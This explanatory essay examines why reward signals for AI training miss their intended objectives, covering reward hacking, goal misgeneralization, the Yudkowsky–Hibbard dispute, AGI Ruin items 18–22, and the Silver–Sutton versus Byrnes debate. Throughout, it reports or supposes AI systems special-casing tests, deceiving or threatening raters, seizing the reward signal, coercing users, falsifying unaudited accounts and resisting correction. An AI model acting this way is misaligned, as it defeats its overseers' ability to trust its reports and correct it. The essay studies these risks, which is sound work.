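# Why reward signals for AI are hard to get right, and the case that this is central to AI risk

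## How training by reward works and what it measures

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a reward function gives the attempt a numerical score called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward function can be a rule, a program or a model. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, use reinforcement learning to make them better at mathematics, programming, conversation and office work.

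The intended objective is what developers or users want an AI system to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. A computer can seldom measure it directly, so developers base the reward on a proxy, such as passed tests instead of working code, or a user's rating instead of the answer's helpfulness. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and others argue that present methods cannot reliably close the gap between the proxy and the objective, and that the gap becomes lethal once systems are capable enough. Judging that argument requires knowing what the reward is and what it does during training.

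### From predicting text to earning reward

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developers cut an enormous collection of writing and code into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gives a figure of 33 trillion training tokens for the larger of its two models. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives only a range, more than 10 trillion tokens of text. After this stage, a model can continue almost any document plausibly, but it may well follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

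Developers next train the model to imitate example answers and then use reinforcement learning, which *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) treats as a standard stage. The closed laboratories publish less about their methods, though OpenAI confirms that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason. The stages can repeat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this part of training, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, the model that made the method famous. Its developers trained it to imitate a small set of worked examples, then trained it by reward, then trained it to imitate the best of its own outputs, and then trained it by reward again.

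How much reinforcement learning contributes to a model's performance varies a good deal. DeepSeek skipped the imitation stage for an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and reinforcement learning alone raised its accuracy on a hard American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9%, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller contribution in a small coding model. Imitating a stronger model's solutions took that model from 21.7% to 46.7% of the points at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, and reinforcement learning added less than two points more. Some developers now apply the reward indirectly. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, using rewards suited to each field, and then trained the final model to match their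 outputs.

### One step of reinforcement

The model's way of choosing what to write is its policy, and each step of reinforcement learning makes a small change to the policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training shows the scale. At each step the company drew 32 questions and had the model write 16 separate attempts at each, 512 in all. The attempts differed because the model picks its tokens partly at random. The reward function scored every attempt, and the algorithm compared each one with the other attempts at the same question. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, an account of a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, use a very simple form of this comparison. The credit A for an attempt is its reward r minus the average reward of its group, which for 16 attempts comes to:

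Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₁₆) / 16

The algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of an attempt more probable in that context if the credit is positive, and less probable if it is negative. It then repeats the process with the next batch of questions. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 such steps.

If all the attempts at a question score alike, each gets zero credit and the model learns nothing from that question. Ficek and colleagues point out that this kind of training therefore works mainly on problems the model solves some of the time. Credit also applies to the attempt as a whole. In their runs, an attempt could be as long as 255,000 tokens and received a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, so a sound deduction and a lucky guess in the same successful attempt are reinforced equally. The model does not need to see its reward, because the training algorithm uses it to adjust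 the model's weights, making some behaviours more frequent and others rarer.

Optimization pressure is how hard training pushes the score up. DeepSeek's formula for R1 restrains it with a small penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. Ettinger and colleagues dropped that penalty, as Ficek and colleagues did, and reported that this did not lead to over-optimization.

### Where the reward comes from

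The simplest source of reward is a rule that a programmer writes by hand. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for placing its reasoning between designated tags. It also rewarded the proportion of words in the target language, to stop the model from mixing languages in its reasoning. This second rule slightly lowered the model's performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people find the result easier to read. It is easy to write a precise rule that rewards the wrong thing. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm raised that face by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

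Nobody knows how to write a rule for a considerate reply or a clear summary, but people can usually say which of two they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on this. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

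If answers A and B have equal scores, a person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. If A scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 88%. Once fitted, the reward model can score any number of answers that no person has read. The drawback, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is that the method compresses varied, context-dependent human values into a single number.

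The grader (whatever scores the output) need not be a person, even at the start of this process. To train one of R1's reward models, DeepSeek had one of its earlier models judge 66,000 pairs of answers. For DeepSeek-V4, it stopped using conventional reward models. Instead, the model itself grades answers to hard-to-check tasks against written rubrics, using only a small set of human annotations. Other developers still use the older approach. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which describes an NVIDIA model, lists RLHF as a separate stage after training on checkable tasks.

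The third source of reward is automatic checks, in which a program compares a mathematical answer with a reference answer or runs code against a set of tests. Ficek and colleagues compiled and ran each program their model wrote, and gave a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. Developers now treat a wider range of tasks this way. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA ran one stage of "verifiable reward" training that covered software, search, office work, safety and chat.

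Checks of this kind are nearly objective for a sum with one right answer, but for code, a person or a program has to write the tests. For several of Olmo 3's coding datasets, an automated pipeline rewrote the problems and generated both solutions and tests. Ettinger and colleagues ran the tests against the solutions, kept the problems whose solutions passed more than 80% of the tests, and removed the tests that those solutions failed. Code that passes the remaining tests therefore agrees with one machine-written solution on the inputs that the pipeline included.

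### A coding task in numbers

Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts lists, and the tests are four particular lists. A program can pass by sorting them, but it can also pass by recognising them and returning stored answers, which wouldn't work for any other list. Programmers call this special-casing the tests.

Now suppose that 5% of the model's attempts solve the problem, 20% special-case the tests, and the remaining 75% fail. The average reward is 0.25, and the formula above gives these credits:

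| Kind of attempt | Share of attempts | Reward | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the problem | 5% | 1 | +0.75 |
| Special-cases the tests | 20% | 1 | +0.75 |
| Fails the tests | 75% | 0 | −0.25 |

Every passing attempt gets +0.75, whether it is honest or a cheat. Four out of five passing attempts are cheats, so this step mostly reinforces cheating. The reward signal doesn't show this, because the reward function gives both kinds of program the same score. DeepSeek's version of the formula also divides by the spread of the rewards, which changes the size of the credits, but both kinds still get equal credit.

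Small groups can make this worse. With 16 attempts per group, about 43% of groups would contain at least one special-casing program and no honest solution, and in those groups the training step can reinforce only cheating.

If training then doubled the frequency of every passing attempt, the pass rate would rise from 25% to 50%. The model would have improved, with honest solutions rising from 5% to 10% of attempts, but cheating would also rise from 20% to 40%. A developer who watched only the pass rate would credit the model with five times its actual ability. These percentages are invented, but *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that current coding agents often hard-code answers to the tests that check their work.

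### The boat race

The standard example of a misplaced reward comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had been training agents on video games, including a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced, and trained the agent on it.

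The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

Krakovna and colleagues later presented the case as one of bad "reward shaping", meaning extra reward that developers give along the way to make the real goal easier to learn. In OpenAI's own account, the points were the game's score. The researchers used this existing measure, which looked close enough to what they wanted, rather than designing a reward themselves. The learning algorithm also worked as intended, because its job was to raise the score. Anyone who watched the boat could see the problem, but someone who saw only the scores would have thought it was an excellent player.

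The researchers' problem was reward misspecification, a mismatch between what the reward function scores highly and the intended objective. Wang and colleagues define a reward as misspecified when it does not preserve the true objective's ranking of possible outputs. The game's score ranked circling above finishing, and the sorting tests ranked two programs equally even though one was worthless. Reward hacking is the resulting behaviour, in which a system scores highly in a way that fails the intended objective. The term does not imply that the system broke into anything or meant to deceive anyone.

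Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the more general observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Among people playing CoastRunners in the ordinary way, a high score may have been fair evidence of good racing. But training favored whatever scored best, which turned out to be something human players had little reason to try. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in reward models. Early in training, a high score goes with real quality, but strong optimization then pushes the policy towards unusual outputs on which the reward model is unreliable. DeepSeek planned around this in 2025 by keeping such models out of R1's reasoning tasks. In the final stage of training, it used preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked reward hacking.

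### Two ways for training to miss

In the boat race and the sorting task, the reward function gave the unwanted behaviour a high score. Researchers often call this outer misalignment, meaning that the reward scores the wrong thing. Inner misalignment is a separate failure, in which the system learns something other than what the reward scores. This can happen even when the reward is right.

Suppose OpenAI had corrected its mistake and rewarded the boat only for finishing quickly, but every training course ran from left to right across the map. A boat that had learned to reach the finish line and a boat that had learned to head right would receive the same reward on every course. On a course that ran from right to left, the second boat would go the wrong way. This is goal misgeneralization, which means learning a goal that fits the reward in training but differs from the intended one in new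 situations. The change in the course's direction is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system encounters in training and those it encounters later.

One way to tell the two failures apart is to score the bad behaviour with the reward function used in training. The circling boat gets a high score, so the reward is at fault. If the boat that heads right on the reversed course gets no reward, the problem is in what it learned.

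Suppose a coding model is trained against perfect tests, so that special-casing never passes. The model might learn to write correct programs, or it might learn to work out what the grader will accept and produce that. The second habit is reward-seeking, which means choosing actions according to what the system believes the grader rewards. Both habits lead to the same programs under perfect tests, and the programs differ only when the model meets a weaker grader.

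Both failures can occur in the same system. In the sorting example, the reward reinforces special-casing but does not determine what the model learns from it. The model might learn a trick for sorting problems or a general tendency to pass tests by any available means.

Researchers use these terms loosely. Wang and colleagues, for instance, list goal misgeneralization among the terms synonymous with or closely related to reward hacking. Merging the two hides a practical difference. A more accurate reward function would have fixed the behavior of the circling boat but not of the boat that heads right, because the second boat's reward was already accurate. Its training lacked a course that ran the other way.

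## The argument that no available reward captures what people want

Anyone who watched the circling boat could have suggested a better reward, such as points for progress round the course. Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to make a similar repair for the broad aims that people would give a very capable AI. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) illustrates the argument with two examples. In the first, people press a reward button whenever the AI pleases them, and the AI's fixed goal is the reward. The AI may go on to fill the solar system with computer memory that stores an ever larger reward total. In the second, developers train an AI to make humans smile. The AI may end up with a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy, and cover the solar system with them.

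These outcomes are deliberately absurd. The reasoning behind them is clearest in Yudkowsky's dispute with a computer scientist who thought the smiley faces were too absurd to count as an objection.

### The dispute with Bill Hibbard

Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted superintelligent machines, which would be far more capable than any person, to love human beings. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001) rejects rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics because they are ambiguous and a clever machine might look for loopholes. Hibbard proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result of this learning into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discouraged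 it.

The plan is close in structure to RLHF. Hibbard also warned that rewarding a machine for average happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people.

In 2006 Yudkowsky drafted a book chapter that used the plan as an example of technical failure. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) complained that the chapter confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one primitive kind of neural network. In a longer email, *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), he argued that the smiley-face example contradicts itself, because it assumes a machine intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a human being. People agree very widely about what counts as a human, and he thought a machine rewarded for agreeing with people when learning categories would learn to classify as they do.

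Yudkowsky granted in *Magical Categories* (2008) that a superintelligence could tell the two apart. A program can detect that two images differ by comparing their pixels. Deciding which images belong together is harder, because nothing in an image marks it as an example of a smile. A person supplies the label, and the machine has to infer the rule that person was following.

He illustrated this with a story that he had never managed to trace and that may not be true. Researchers working for the US Army collected 200 photographs, half showing camouflaged tanks among trees and half showing only trees. They trained a neural network on 100 of the photographs, and it classified the other 100 perfectly. But in the Pentagon's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise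 the weather. Someone who wanted a weather detector could have trained it on the same photographs and labels.

Some arithmetic shows how little the labels settle. A black-and-white image of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images. A concept, in this sense, is a rule that answers yes or no for every possible image, which makes 2^N possible concepts. Each newly labelled image eliminates half of the concepts that remain. After n labelled images:

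concepts that still fit the data = 2^(N − n)

For any n that people could collect, this number is still enormous. The learner's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some concepts over others, must therefore determine which of the remaining concepts it learns.

The same count applies to cats and road signs, but neural networks learn to recognise those quite well because their inductive bias happens to suit the task. That bias may or may not suit human values in cases unlike any in the training data. Yudkowsky expects trouble in such cases, because people decide them using values that played no part in labelling the old ones. His example is Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman whose family fought in court over whether to keep her alive. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not learn from them what to do about her, because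 nobody there was on life support.

Yudkowsky also argued that rewarding smiles would be a mistake even with a perfect smile detector, because smiles are only a proxy for happiness. A weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the reward would appear to work. An AI with its own advanced nanotechnology could wire a face into a permanent smile and then make copies. By 2004 Hibbard had suggested using people's expressions of agreement to correct the machine's idea of happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would then mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes.

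Hibbard's position on classification looks stronger now than it did then, because AI models can tell a cartoon face from a person and describe both much as people do. But in the 2006 exchange, Hibbard abandoned the idea of fixing the machine's recognition of happiness in advance, and wrote that he would intervene if anyone wanted to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. In a later note, *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged a mistake.

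### Complex and fragile values

By 2006 Hibbard had also added several conditions. The machine should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it would gain nothing by killing unhappy people. It should combine people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason to increase or reduce the number of people. It should give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Each condition supplies something a simpler version left out, and Yudkowsky thinks the complete list is very long.

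This argument is the thesis that human value is complex. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a device that brings about any outcome its user specifies. In his example, your mother is trapped in a burning building, and you wish for her to be far from its centre. The device can grant the wish by hurling her out. If you add that she must survive, she could still be left with terrible burns, so you would have to specify her health too.

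The exact version of the thesis uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. The digits of pi never end, but a short program can print them, so their complexity is low. Yudkowsky claims that a program reproducing every judgement a person would make about outcomes would be finite but long. People value many things, and these do not reduce to happiness or any other single quantity.

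Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human value is fragile as well as complex, so a nearly complete list of values often would not give a nearly good result. If an AI's values omitted only the human dislike of boredom, the future that best satisfied its values might be one excellent experience repeated for ever. If they omitted contact with reality, the AI might put everyone into a pleasant simulation. If they omitted consciousness, it might build a flourishing civilisation with nobody there to experience it.

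All three cases remove a whole component and suppose that something very powerful optimises the rest. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has pointed out that these are quite specific ways for values to be slightly different. A system that learned values from many examples might get every component slightly wrong without losing any, and the thought experiments don't show that this would be a disaster.

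Yudkowsky's later case does not require an AI to share everything people value. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe that he wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said he would accept a powerful AI with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks full human values are too complicated to teach on the first attempt, and he expects no second attempt once a system is dangerous enough. But items 18, 19 and 20, which concern the reward signal, would apply to a simple goal too.

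### What a reward signal leaves out

According to item 18, a high reward is not reliable evidence that a system did what its operators wanted. If a person scores an AI's report, the AI can earn a high score by writing a good report, but also by deceiving or threatening that person, or by taking over the computer that records the score. The training algorithm receives the same number in every case. Yudkowsky says this would remain true even if training worked perfectly and produced an AI that cared about exactly the reward. He argues that if such an AI were capable enough, its best strategy would be to kill everyone who might interfere and keep control of the reward signal for good.

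Item 19 extends the point from people to sensors. A training program never has access to the world itself, only to data such as text, test results and camera images. Let s be the state of the world, O(s) the data that reach the computer, and R the reward function. Then:

reward = R(O(s))

A cleaning robot's reward might be a function R of its camera's image. In state s₁ the room is clean. In state s₂ the room is filthy, and a photograph of a clean room covers the lens. The camera sends the same image in both states, so O(s₁) = O(s₂), and no choice of R, however clever, can give them different rewards. The four sorting tests in the earlier example had the same weakness.

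A second camera would reveal the photograph. Each extra sensor rules out some situations that look right but are wrong, but Yudkowsky holds that dangerous ones remain for any set of sensors we know how to build. The formula is hard to argue with, though how much it matters in practice depends on what the system can do, since a robot cannot cover a lens it cannot reach. It also depends on whether the system is trying to get reward, which training does not guarantee.

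Item 20 is about raters whom nobody has deceived or threatened. People make random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, and systematic ones, which do not. Suppose each rating equals an answer's true quality plus a constant bias b and some random noise with standard deviation σ. The average of n independent ratings is then typically wrong by about:

b ± σ/√n

A hundred times as many ratings would cut the noise to a tenth and leave b where it was.

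Suppose raters overvalue confident answers by 2 points. A confident wrong answer worth 1 point will then seem to be worth 3, more than a hesitant correct answer worth 2. Under the preference formula used in RLHF, raters will choose the wrong answer 73% of the time. A reward model that accurately predicts their choices will score the wrong answer higher, so training will push the policy towards confident mistakes. Making the reward model better at predicting raters will not help, because the raters themselves prefer the wrong answer.

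Developers could subtract the bias if they knew its size. Researchers can measure such errors in experiments where the true objective is known. Elsewhere, someone has to decide which of a rater's choices are mistakes, and there is a proof that this can't be determined from the choices alone. Yudkowsky takes item 20 much further and says that perfectly maximising human ratings would kill the raters. The arithmetic shows only that training will favour whatever people overrate, which may be flattery or padding. His conclusion also requires a system that can search far beyond familiar answers and has the power to act on what it finds.

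### The objection that models already understand values

When Yudkowsky wrote about the burning building, no computer could give sensible advice on how to rescue someone's mother, but language models can now do so easily. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that this removes a large part of the difficulty.

Barnett separates the problem of producing a function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does from the problem of getting an AI to pursue what that function scores highly. He quotes MIRI's researchers to show that they expected trouble with both. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps filling a cauldron until the room floods, as a fairly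 realistic picture of how an AI could go wrong.

Unlike the broom, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, generally did what users meant, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett stresses that it gave those answers openly, since an AI could understand human values perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing. If a model reports its judgements, developers can describe an outcome to it, ask whether the outcome is good, and use the reply as a value function. On this view, the complexity of value shows only that people should let machines learn values instead of trying to write them down. Developers have since moved some way in this direction, as DeepSeek did when it had V4 grade its own answers.

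Grace made a related point about faces in 2022. Nobody can write down exactly what makes an image a human face, and a description that left out the nose would give horrible results. But image models trained on photographs draw convincing faces. If learning can capture one complicated and apparently fragile concept so well, it might capture others.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues reply that they always expected a capable AI to know what people want. They say the difficulty is getting it to want the same thing, much as a con artist may understand a victim's hopes without sharing them. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky says that the essay is about how much would have to go into an AI's preferences and did not predict that AIs would fail to understand people. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Soares, allows that human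 concepts might become tangled up with an AI's drives, but still calls caring in exactly the right way "a narrow target".

Each side has conceded something. Barnett agrees that MIRI never expected AIs to be ignorant of human values. He does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them, or that anyone has fully solved the problem of specifying them. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to handle language so well before it could match humans in general science. Yudkowsky had once applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Soares granted that language models do not raise one possible worry, that an AI might develop with very little exposure to humanity.

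Barnett seems to be right about the wish-granting device. Software can now judge ordinary outcomes roughly as a person would, and nobody had to write the list of values by hand. But serving as a reward is harder than answering questions, because people mostly ask a model about situations they have thought of, whereas a reward function has to judge outputs that training has selected for their high scores. A grader that misjudges one output in a million may be excellent for conversation and still fail as a reward once training finds that output. Reward models already have this weakness, which is why DeepSeek restricted their use in training R1.

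Grading models also leave the problems with the signal unsolved, because they judge descriptions of outcomes, and those descriptions can be false. Defenders of learned graders can reply that checking work is often easier than doing it, and that people can use other software to help them check. That reply may well hold for a long time, but we can't tell from a model's sensible answers to ethical questions whether the reply will hold for systems much more capable than their graders.

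### Rewards measured in the world

David Silver and Richard Sutton want AI training to rely less on human judgement. Silver worked on AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they object to rating an AI's actions before anyone has seen the consequences. They argue that an AI trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. They would instead use "grounded" rewards, which come from what happens after the AI acts. A grounded reward for a cake recipe could come from someone who has eaten the cake, but not from an expert's opinion of the recipe.

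Exam results, profits, carbon dioxide levels and the strength of a new material could all supply rewards. No single measurement would make an AI generally useful, so Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that combines measurements to suit the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, a simple version might be:

reward = w₁ × heart-rate score + w₂ × hours of sleep + w₃ × steps taken

The AI learns to increase this reward while a second process adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ according to how satisfied the user is. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of learning.

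They also present this as a safety measure, because people could use it to correct a bad reward gradually. Their example is a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips uses up the whole Earth. Under their scheme, signs of human concern would change the reward long before that happened. They accept that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and that people have fewer chances to intervene when AIs act on their own for long periods.

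Measured signals would help with some of the errors in item 20, since confident prose does not bias a heart-rate monitor. They would not address item 19, because the monitor's reading is still sense data. The user's satisfaction, which adjusts the weights, can be manipulated in the way item 18 describes.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works on this type of AI, agrees with Silver and Sutton that it is likely to be powerful. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) considers how an AI could raise the reward in their fitness example. The AI could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to lengthen their sleep, or threaten to kill them unless they exercise. An AI rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the AI could force the user to give favourable feedback.

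Byrnes argues that even if the system could combine 100 different measurements, every way of weighting them would reward some dangerous behaviour if an AI pursued it hard enough, so a sophisticated method of choosing the weights would only change which dangerous behaviour is rewarded. He admits that the proposal is vague and that he may have misread this part of it.

The two sides differ most sharply over gradual correction. Byrnes agrees that developers today can train an AI, notice it doing something silly, switch it off, change the reward and try again, and he expects this to keep working for a good while. He thinks it will fail once an AI can plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. Such an AI could behave well until correction was no longer possible. Shorter-term goals, such as improving someone's fitness over the next hour, might reduce the danger, but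 an AI limited to them wouldn't do the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

Neither side has an experiment that settles this. The behaviour Byrnes describes requires an AI that pursues its reward, or something close to it, and has the means to coerce people. Silver and Sutton offer a sketch, and their main support for gradual correction is an analogy with how people set goals for one another and revise them when someone games the system. Byrnes thinks the analogy fails because most people have innate social drives, such as empathy and a wish to follow norms, and an AI trained on heart rates and exam results would lack them. He takes the apparent kindness of today's language models as some real evidence in those models' favour, since they learned their habits largely from human writing. He thinks some reward function probably exists that would make the new kind of AI care about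 people, and he is looking for it, but he says nobody has found it yet.

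## The argument that training may not instil the goal it rewards

Byrnes wants a reward function that would produce an AI that cares about people. Even if the function accurately measured how people were faring, an AI trained on it could end up caring about something else. For this reason, Yudkowsky thinks even a perfect reward would not be enough.

Yudkowsky grants that alignment (getting an AI to pursue the intended objective) would be "easier than the present case" if a training score captured exactly what people wanted. He still wouldn't call it easy, because he doubts that training on a score produces a system that pursues what the score measures. The safety researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout online) quotes him on this point in a set of replies to *AGI Ruin*. Items 10, 16, 17 and 21 of *AGI Ruin* give Yudkowsky's reasons and are easiest to follow as a single argument.

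### Why good behaviour leaves the goal open

According to item 10 of the MIRI list, teaching an AI by reward alone not to kill its operators would require letting it try and then penalising the attempt, which nobody can do with an AI that might succeed. Developers therefore train AI where failure is survivable, and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where failure would be fatal. In those situations the stakes are higher, and the AI is also more capable and has options that a weaker system never had. Developers also cannot give an AI a million practice runs at a large real-world task, as they can with coding problems.

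Eight members of DeepMind's alignment team commented anonymously on the whole list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, without speaking for the company. One asked why developers should rely on good behaviour carrying over to dangerous situations instead of training for it there. Developers can partly do this by simulating such situations. For example, they could put an AI in a fake computer network, give it a chance to escape, and penalise it for trying. Yudkowsky expects such training to produce patches that fail in a much more capable system. Two of the DeepMind commenters thought researchers could still usefully study these problems in safe settings.

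If training covered every situation an AI would ever meet, its goal would hardly matter. Because training can't do that, the AI's behaviour elsewhere depends on what it has learned to pursue. Suppose an AI keeps a company's accounts and earns a reward whenever they are accurate, and suppose the auditors who check them never miss an error. The AI might learn to keep accurate accounts, or it might learn to keep accounts that will pass an audit. Both goals lead to the same accounts and the same reward. The accurate behaviour is evidence about the goal only to the extent that one goal makes it more likely than the other:

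odds after testing = odds before testing × P(accurate accounts | wants accuracy) / P(accurate accounts | wants to pass audits)

Suppose a developer thinks, before any testing, that the AI is four times as likely to have learned to pass audits as to have learned accuracy. In training, both probabilities on the right are 1, so the odds are still four to one after a million accurate sets of accounts.

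The developer could better separate the two goals by convincing the AI that nobody will audit certain accounts, and then auditing them anyway. If an AI that only wants to pass audits would falsify half of these accounts, finding ten honest sets would multiply the odds that the AI wants accuracy by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Odds of four to one against would become 256 to one in favour. But an AI that only wants to pass audits will also keep these accounts honestly if it suspects a hidden audit, and then the test provides no evidence about which goal it has.

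In item 17, Yudkowsky makes the broader claim that present methods offer no general way to put a chosen goal into a system or check that it is there, because the training algorithm can score only what the system does. A system with the wrong goal might behave well to fool its developers. The DeepMind team was divided on this. Two members mostly disagreed because they thought interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, could solve the problem. Another thought that the necessary tools and understanding did not yet exist.

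The result in the example depended heavily on the developer's initial odds. Those odds depend on the training algorithm's inductive bias, so a long list of bad goals that fit the training data does not show that a bad goal is likely. *IABIED Book Review*, an assessment of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, gives one reason a bad goal might be likely, which is that a bias towards simplicity favours a proxy if it is simpler than the intended objective and fits the training data equally well. This argument may be weaker for language models, which already represent complicated human ideas such as honesty before anyone rewards them.

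In item 16, Yudkowsky writes that even hard training on an exact and simple score does not produce a system that continues to pursue that score when its environment changes. He expects the first high-scoring solutions that training finds to have some other goal. This was among the items the DeepMind team agreed with most, though one member called the claim "more false than not". That member accepted that training does not guarantee the right goal, but argued that it usually pushes a system towards pursuing what the score measures.

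### Why abilities might carry over further than goals

Item 21 concerns what happens as the system becomes more capable. Suppose the accounting AI believes that a bankrupt customer will pay its bills. When the money does not arrive, training adjusts whatever produced the wrong forecast. In Yudkowsky's phrase, "reality hits back" at false beliefs. The same facts would correct the same error in almost any system, so learning pushes very different systems towards similar beliefs and ways of reasoning.

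A desire to pass audits, by contrast, leads to accurate accounts as long as the audits are perfect, so training has nothing to correct. If the AI later runs a company that nobody audits, it will still be skilled at accounting and can use that skill to hide losses. Yudkowsky adds in item 22 that general intelligence has a fairly simple core that training can find, and that alignment has no comparable core. He concludes that once abilities begin to carry over to very different situations, they will carry over further than alignment does.

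Turner doubts that alignment has a separate tendency to fail in new situations. In his TurnTrout replies, he imagines developers who want an AI to care about bananas. If the AI cares about fruit in general and only pretends to prefer bananas, it had the wrong goal from the start. If it does care about bananas, it has a reason to preserve that goal as it becomes more capable, because losing the goal would mean fewer bananas. Turner says this argument for safety is not conclusive. The argument makes the goals a system learns early especially important, and it applies to bad goals as well as good ones, since an AI that cared about fruit would have the same reason to resist correction.

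The DeepMind team also split over items 21 and 22. One member mostly agreed with item 21 but was somewhat hopeful because people manage to apply their values in new circumstances. The team's ratings are a rough guide to its views, because members often accepted a statement while disagreeing about how much danger followed from it.

### Evolution as the main example

So far the argument shows that training could instil the wrong goal. Yudkowsky's main evidence that it will is human evolution, which he calls the only case we know about. Natural selection favours genes that raise an organism's inclusive genetic fitness, which is its success in passing on its genes, including the copies that its relatives carry. The comparison works like this:

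| | Evolution | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the changes | Natural selection | The training algorithm |
| What changes | Genes | The model's weights |
| The score | Inclusive genetic fitness | The reward |
| The learned goals | Desires for sweet food, sex and company | Whatever the system comes to pursue |
| The original conditions | The lives of our distant ancestors | Training tasks |
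| The new conditions | Artificial sweeteners and contraception | Use in the world, with more ability and more options |

Chapter 4 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, "You Don't Get What You Train For", restates the argument for a general audience. According to *IABIED Book Review*, the chapter describes two aliens trying to predict what humans will want once they have evolved. One reasons that evolution selects only for fitness, and so expects people to eat only for nutrition and have sex only to produce children. The other expects people to have a collection of desires that used to go along with fitness. The second alien turns out to be right, since people eat sucralose, a sweetener with no calories, and have sex with contraception.

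These examples count as evidence because ignorance does not explain them. A couple using contraception know that sex can lead to children, and they use that knowledge to prevent it. Many people who understand evolution do not want to maximise their fitness. By analogy, an AI might come to understand exactly what its developers rewarded and not care about it.

For most of human history, acting on evolved desires usually promoted genetic fitness. Yudkowsky points out in *AGI Ruin* that this was still true after farming began, about 40,000 years into what he counts as humanity's 50,000-year rise. Desires and fitness diverged late and quickly, with modern technology. Soares made the same point on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that a taste for sugar and fat led our ancestors to eat healthily until people invented foods like Oreos and Doritos.

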